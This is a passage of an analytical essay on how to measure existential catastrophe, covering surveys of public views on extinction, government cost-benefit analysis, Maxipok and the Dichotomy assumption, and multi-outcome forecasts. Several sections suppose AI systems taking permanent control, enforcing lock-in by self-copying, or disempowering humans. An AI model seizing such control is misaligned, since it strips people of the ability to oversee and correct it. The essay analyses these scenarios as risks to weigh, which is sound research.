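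| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without a prompt, most people outside the existential risk group thought the first 80% of deaths made a bigger difference than the last 20%. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation versions, which weaken the focus on human deaths, support this explanation, although the effect of sterilisation in the American sample could be due to chance. Describing a very good future had by far the largest effect. The percentages leave out participants who ranked the three outcomes differently, but the figure still rises from 19%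 to 67% if we count everyone in the British sample.

So ordinary people can care about a lost future when somebody describes it to them. This supports the idea behind Bostrom's and Ord's definitions that a catastrophe can be mainly a loss of potential. But the experiment doesn't test the most controversial part of the measure, because in its scenarios humanity either died out or recovered completely. Most of the loss in MacAskill's illustration comes from futures in which humanity survives but falls short of its potential.

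To test that part, researchers could ask people to compare extinction, a future about as good as today, and a very good future. If these are worth 0, 0.1 and 1, improving a future like today's into a very good one gains nine times as much value as avoiding extinction to get a future like today's. Many people would probably say that avoiding extinction matters more. In another sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, yet 78% called human extinction bad. These participants seem to value survival even if the future isn't wonderful.

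Using the measure also requires people to multiply probabilities by values, and some evidence suggests they don't set priorities this way. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

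The median American in both samples put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. Participants in the first sample thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction deserved to be the top priority. The corresponding figures for 143 Chinese participants were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. When these participants answered the same question about human extinction, their median was 9.5%, compared with 20% for participants who hadn't considered the city. But they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than the other participants did.

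In another experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value. One example in the course was a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill so many people that preparing for it would be worthwhile. Most of the trained participants passed the practice questions. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current issues) to 3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction), the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68.

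A longer course might work better, and some participants may already have been weighing probabilities against stakes. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. In any case, a government can't expect voters to spend even 15 minutes learning to interpret a statistic.

### The words that pollsters and campaigners use

People understand plain descriptions of what could go wrong with AI. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. Many Americans therefore already distinguish between losing control and dying out, without needing a theory of value.

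The polls also show that people can agree on what extinction means and still give inconsistent estimates of how likely it is. More than half of YouGov's respondents called the destruction of humanity by AI likely, whereas the median American in Coleman and colleagues' samples gave extinction from all causes a 5% chance this century. YouGov asked later and set no deadline, and "somewhat likely" can mean many things, but the difference is still striking. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people attending a talk at Harvard University answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Their median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, so we can infer little about the general public from this result.

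Worry about extinction doesn't necessarily displace other worries. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

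Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The warnings of September 2026 attracted far more attention than earlier ones, though it is too early to know whether this will last. A share of future value lost would be even harder to connect to anyone's life, because people can imagine dying but hardly anyone can imagine 92% of the value of a future that nobody has described.

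Campaigners have made their case without the measure. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of prominent people signed. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes the statement. The signatories didn't have to agree on how likely extinction was, or on how much the future would be worth if humanity survived.

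In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose list of dangers included economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and the loss of freedom and dignity, as well as extinction. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. People who fear tyranny and people who fear extinction can sign it for different reasons. Such a list covers bad futures in which people survive, as the share of value lost is meant to, but it doesn't show how bad each danger is compared with the others.

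Public warnings about AI also vary more than the word "doom" suggests. Hubinger spoke of everyone dying, while Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could mean extinction, a collapse from which people later recover, or a permanent dictatorship. So critics of measuring catastrophe by the share of value lost can't assume that every P(doom) is as clear as an extinction forecast.

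A clearer explanation wouldn't win over people who reject the measure's assumptions. In *Democratising Risk*, the book-chapter version of their earlier paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) repeat their objection that most people don't share the moral outlook behind defining existential risk as lost value. A government department that adopted any particular estimate would be choosing a moral theory for everyone.

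### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments may not need any estimate of the future's value to justify doing much more about catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. These agencies estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, for example from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. They use this evidence to calculate the value of a statistical life, the amount a government should spend to save one life on average.

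Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Drawing on Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk over the next century at 17% or more, which comes to about 1.85% per decade. They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation for the United States has four steps:

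1. A catastrophe that kills five billion out of fewer than nine billion people gives each American at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
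4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefits exceed the costs even under these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost even if future generations didn't matter. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if the programme cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and if the figures for the value of a life and the discount rate are less cautious.

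The cost-benefit case for spending on AI is especially strong. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments can't rely on the longtermist case for preventing catastrophes because it would demand too much of the present generation. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, then even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that acted on this reasoning might have to raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would soon remove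 it. A policy of minimising the expected share of value lost could be just as demanding, since the formula doesn't limit what the present generation should give up.

The formula also doesn't put a price on reducing risk. With Flourishing at 0.1, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points raises the expected value of the future by 0.0001. A finance ministry can't tell from this whether the cut is worth $400 billion or $400. It would first have to decide how much the present generation owes to the distant future, which is the question voters are likely to dispute. Cost-benefit analysis does produce a dollar figure, though a contestable one, because it starts from what people are willing to pay for their own safety.

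Shulman and Thornley argue that little would be lost by funding only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, because that would already include the most effective ways of reducing existential risk, and further measures would achieve less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only 0.25 more.

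Under this proposal, citizens decide how much the future is worth to them, but longtermists can still try to persuade them to care more about the distant future. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year for its sake, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by Schubert and colleagues' finding that more people see extinction as uniquely bad once they think about the long term.

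The underlying risks are still hard to check. The claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand possible worlds is a judgement, and no later event will confirm it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids most of the dispute about the value of the future, but it still depends on uncertain forecasts. However, the estimated benefits exceed the costs by such a large margin that much of the spending would be justified even if the forecasts were far too high.

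### What a count of deaths leaves out

The main weakness of this approach is that it counts only deaths. Suppose one policy lowers the risk of extinction over the next decade by one percentage point, and another lowers the risk of a permanent but bloodless dictatorship by the same amount. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, the first would be worth nearly $12 trillion to Americans and the second nothing, because it saves no lives. If we instead measure the share of future value lost, the two policies are about equally valuable, provided the dictatorship would be worth about as little as extinction. If other futures are worth 0.1 on average, each policy adds 0.001 to the expected value of the future.

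Extinction forecasts are easier to understand than estimates of lost future value, partly because they leave out some of the outcomes that people most want to avoid. The number of people killed in a war is clear and useful, but it doesn't show whether the survivors live under occupation. Similarly, a government that tracked only the probability of extinction could report complete success while a few people, or AI systems, took permanent control of everyone else.

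Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much as a longtermist policy. Their argument covers reductions in existential risk, mostly from catastrophes that kill billions, so anyone who accepts MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing will think it leaves out most of what matters. Voters who reject that estimate may still want protection against a permanent dictatorship, and a government can take that into account without adopting MacAskill's benchmark.

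Policymakers could ask citizens what they would pay to prevent permanent tyranny or the loss of human control, as well as to avoid dying. Shulman and Thornley would already count what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments, and US agencies have done something similar when assessing rules on disabled access and prison rape. The answers would be rough, and people might change them after thinking about what "permanent" means. But the question is about an outcome that 63% of Americans in YouGov's poll already considered likely in some form, and people can answer it without deciding how good the best feasible future would be.

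## What a single probability leaves out, and the measures in between

Because lost value is hard to measure, one could instead try to lower a single number, the probability of existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's Maxipok rule recommends. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He had already argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk.

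People who follow Maxipok don't have to estimate how good the futures that avoid catastrophe will be. Forethought describes an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. On that reading, a future worth 0.1 of the best feasible one and a future worth 0.9 are both OK, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the second.

This wouldn't matter if surviving futures were all about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi in January 2026, calls the necessary assumption Dichotomy. It holds that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe's value will almost certainly be either near zero or near some high value, and that nothing we do can produce a future outside those two clusters. The upper cluster needn't be close to the best feasible future. Suppose every surviving future is worth between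 0.098 and 0.102. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top gains 0.004, whereas turning a worthless future into a typical surviving one gains 0.1, or 25 times as much. We could then ignore differences between surviving futures, as long as we could affect the chance of survival.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse report a common view that the outcomes of superintelligent AI are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* objects that an AI could reliably do the tasks people set it and still leave wild animals suffering, digital minds badly treated and rival powers at risk of a catastrophic war.

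### Whether surviving futures would be alike

Surviving futures might end up alike because good societies keep improving. In a 2013 reply to the researcher Nick Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, since an object that comes close enough to a planet either goes into orbit or hits the surface. Similarly, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

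Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with power over the whole world. He might find out what is morally valuable and not care. If knowing what is good would change his wishes, he could refuse to find out, to protect his current aims.

A better argument for convergence starts from great wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit of selfish spending adds less satisfaction, while each extra unit of moral spending adds about the same amount. If f(x) is 10 ln x and g(y) is 0.001y, the person spends the first 10,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral causes. With a million units, 99% goes to moral causes, even though the moral preference is weak.

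MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would make futures alike. Some selfish wishes, such as living as long as possible, may never level off. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world will stop wanting more money after overtaking everyone else, but if many people want this, they can keep trying to overtake each other forever. Even people who spend nearly everything on moral causes may choose bad ones, such as filling space with temples to their favourite god.

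One reader of the essay replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would share evidence and reach similar moral views. Someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows could not settle their difference this way. Agreement among people who want to do what is right might make futures similar even if their shared view were wrong. But this argument applies only if the people in charge want to do what is right, and the dictator may not.

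Another reason to expect two clusters is that value may have a low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world so far had achieved 99.5% of the greatest possible value, the future could add at most 0.5%, so survival would hardly matter for future value.

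Terrible futures are a further difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the resources of the whole solar system support beings who live very long lives in agony. A new technology would either end this civilisation painlessly before the agony began or lead to ten times as many sufferers. They find it fairly plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of the worse outcome is below one in ten, which would mean that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad. If badness has no limit, the badness of terrible futures will have a long tail, and making a terrible future less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do.

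The same reader thought vast numbers of lives worse than death were unlikely, because the people living them could end them. The exception was suffering that somebody creates to carry out a threat. The argument is fair for free adults, but it doesn't apply to animals or to digital minds whose owners decide when to shut them down.

The last argument for two clusters is that one use of resources may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If ordinary good uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources, a civilisation's future will be either enormously good or worth almost nothing by comparison, depending on whether it makes valorium.

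Reports of extreme joy give this some support, but other evidence counts against it. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount, and pleasure may work in a similar way. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this could be true within each kind of experience but not across kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be vastly better than eating ice cream.

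MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten years are better, or at least not clearly worse. But they trust human intuitions only so far here, because evolution may have given people a greater capacity for pain than for joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve those chances by as much in so short a time. Beings designed differently might experience far greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the argument.

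### Dividing the future between groups

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 0.3, but their share could be any other percentage. MacAskill and Assadi think such a division could last because a star system may be easy to defend. An attacker has to cross an enormous distance, and the defenders can surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants.

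The reader suggested that division could support Dichotomy instead, since the differences between very many groups would average out. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of making valorium, and groups that don't make it create nothing of value. With ten equal groups, the future's value has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.095. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation falls to 0.003, so surviving futures cluster tightly around the average. But people may be able to change that average. If wider moral debate before space settlement raised every group's chance from 10% to 12%, surviving futures would be worth about 0.12. With an 80% chance of survival, that would add 0.016 to expected value, almost as much as the 0.020 gained by removing every risk to survival.

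Defenders of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue that only extinction has permanent effects, because the effects of wars and dictatorships eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly, keeping backups and checking that their goals hadn't drifted. MacAskill and Assadi add that this defence would justify preventing only the end of all civilisation that began on Earth. An AI takeover wouldn't count, even if it killed every human, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. The defence is therefore a poor one for anyone whose P(doom) is mainly about AI takeover.

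### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom himself called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best. One critic of MacAskill and Assadi therefore thought the rule should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow, and that asking whether it is false was a mistake.

MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter claim about decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. Under this claim, an action that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit must also achieve at least 88% of the greatest benefit possible through reducing existential risk. A single counterexample, such as their case of an authoritarian world government, is enough to refute the claim, but not to show that people would do better with a different rule. The critic wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, with evidence that following it would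 work.

The critic also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most of the things that could become permanent and would predictably take us away from the best outcomes may leave less than 10% of the value the future would otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

How well this works depends on what "most" means. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of lock-in, of which eight destroy 95% of the future's value and two destroy 30%. The eight account for 93% of the expected loss, so someone who followed Maxipok would miss little. If instead two destroyed 95% and eight destroyed 30%, the two would account for only 44%. The weaker claim also covers only losses. A lock-in that raised Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.15 would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't prevent any catastrophe.

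In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom complained that philosophers can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it says only that we should do what is best, which is correct but useless. But he accepted that values and cooperation might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. He suggested aiming for a civilisation that people could trust to settle moral questions well, or to find acceptable compromises. *Beyond Maxipok* regards avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient. It proposes a similar second target, a good process of collective reflection, without committing to any particular version. Both proposals keep the simplicity of Maxipok for disasters and add a goal in case none occurs.

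### Two effects of one action

To see what a single probability can hide, we can compare an action x with a baseline b, in which we waste the money or time we could have used. Let C be existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines four quantities:

- Px is the probability of avoiding C if we take the action.
- Pb is the probability of avoiding C under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if we take the action and avoid C.
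- Kb is the expected value of the future under the baseline if we avoid C.

If a catastrophe is worth nothing, expected value is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives the change in expected value:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the existential impact, from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the trajectory impact, from making surviving futures better.

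Suppose a government puts all advanced AI development under one agency. This raises the probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.85, but it concentrates power, so Flourishing falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The higher chance of survival adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 to expected value, and the drop in Flourishing subtracts 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085, so expected value falls by 0.0035. Someone who looks only at P(doom) would approve the policy because the risk falls from 20% to 15%. The policy breaks even if Flourishing falls to about 0.094, so a 6% loss in the quality of surviving futures cancels the benefit of removing a quarter of the risk.

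The result depends on assigning catastrophe a value of zero. If the catastrophes the agency prevents would have been worth −0.1 on average, preventing them adds another 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the policy becomes a net gain of 0.0015. So even two numbers can be too few when some futures are worse than extinction.

### Reporting more than one number

Forecasters could give separate probabilities for extinction, for permanent disempowerment (humans survive but lose control of their future) and for futures worse than extinction. The categories must not overlap, because an AI takeover may also kill everyone and would then be counted twice. Readers can then weigh the outcomes by their own values, and nobody needs to describe the best feasible future. But these three probabilities don't cover a dull or unjust future that humans choose for themselves, which is where MacAskill expects most of the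 loss.

Describing several outcomes, from best to worst, would cover more of the range. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares sorted futures into seven tiers that he had worked out with Rob Bensinger:

- Strong Utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- Weak Utopia falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations.
- Pretty Good is at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022.
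- Conscious Meh is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh is similar but contains little or no experience.
- Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physically possible.

A forecaster can evidently use seven tiers and still expect the future to hold either all of its potential value or none. Soares estimated how likely each tier was in four scenarios, and warned that his numbers were rough and unstable. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites his 100% chance of utopia, in a scenario where AI development goes well, as an example of assuming that alignment is all that matters.

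The tiers also depend on a theory of value. One reader stopped filling in their own probabilities because they were unsure what "value" meant. Bensinger answered that people should use their own idea of what is good. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around a single star is far worse than a universe full of fairly happy people, so it belongs in Conscious Meh. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit could place the same future several tiers higher.

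Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe outcomes in more familiar terms. In the world they call Futurama, AI reduces poverty and gives more people health care and education, and most of the harm it does is due to human negligence or malice. Their AI-Dystopia has similar technology. People can easily picture such worlds without a theory of value, but choosing between policies may require knowing how much better one world is than another, and scoring them does require such a theory. *P(utopia) is more important than p(doom)* argues that a future in which superintelligence follows normal human values adds hardly anything to expected value compared with a utopia. One commenter thought such a future would be a big win.

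Forecasters could also report the share of value lost under each moral view. That would be honest, but such a wide range of answers may not help a policymaker much.

MacAskill and Assadi propose a test for choosing which issues deserve attention. An issue is a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it could change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least 0.1%. They suggest the rights of digital beings and the governance of space as possible examples. If expected value is 0.08, the threshold is a change of 0.00008. Raising the probability of survival from 80% to 80.08% would meet it, as would raising Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.1001.

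Because the test uses a proportion of current expected value, a more demanding benchmark doesn't affect which issues pass. The zero point still matters, because if terrible futures nearly cancel out good ones, expected value is close to zero and almost every issue passes. How people group issues matters too. Five questions about space that could each change expected value by 0.03% would all fail separately but could pass together. The test also doesn't show whether anyone can influence the decisions, so it is better for drawing up a list of issues than for dividing a budget.

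| Measure | Difficulties it avoids | Difficulties it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities | Demanding benchmark, hidden theory of value, averages that conceal terrible futures | Vague categories, no way to weigh outcomes against each other, no account of disappointing futures under human control |
| Described tiers | A single average, outcomes that are hard to picture | Disagreement about where a future belongs, and in Soares's version a benchmark the size of the universe |
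| Ranges across moral views | Hidden theory of value, need for a common scale | Demanding benchmark, losses above 100%, little help when views disagree |
| The 0.1% test | Demanding benchmark, false precision about the total loss | Need for a theory of value and a zero point, estimates that nobody can check |

### A comfortable life without control

Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world but leave humans with a pleasant life on Earth. Some writers on AI risk consider this plausible because the AI systems would lose very little by sparing humanity but a great deal by giving up the resources of the reachable universe.

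With separate probabilities, this outcome counts as disempowerment. A forecaster might give 5% to extinction, 15% to this comfortable life without control, 1% to futures worse than extinction and 79% to futures under human control. Suppose a policy would lower the chance of extinction to 4%, raise the chance of disempowerment to 17% and lower the chance of human control to 78%. The combined probability of extinction and disempowerment would then rise from 20% to 21%. The separate figures show this trade-off, but they don't settle whether the policy is worthwhile.

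Reporting a range across moral views shows what the decision depends on. On a linear view, the comfortable life is worth almost nothing if the AI systems use the rest of the universe for something worthless, so nearly 100% of the possible value is lost. If futures under human control are worth 0.10 on average, the policy lowers expected value by 0.001. On a view with a low upper limit on value, the comfortable life might be worth 0.6, which is a loss of 40%, and a future under human control might be worth 0.8. The policy then raises expected value by 0.006 − 0.002 = 0.004.

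The linear result also depends on what the AI systems do with everything beyond Earth. If they created value of 0.05, the policy would gain 0.0005 by preventing extinction and lose 0.0005 by giving up human control, so it would break even. A forecast of disempowerment is therefore much more useful if the forecaster also says what the AI systems are likely to want.
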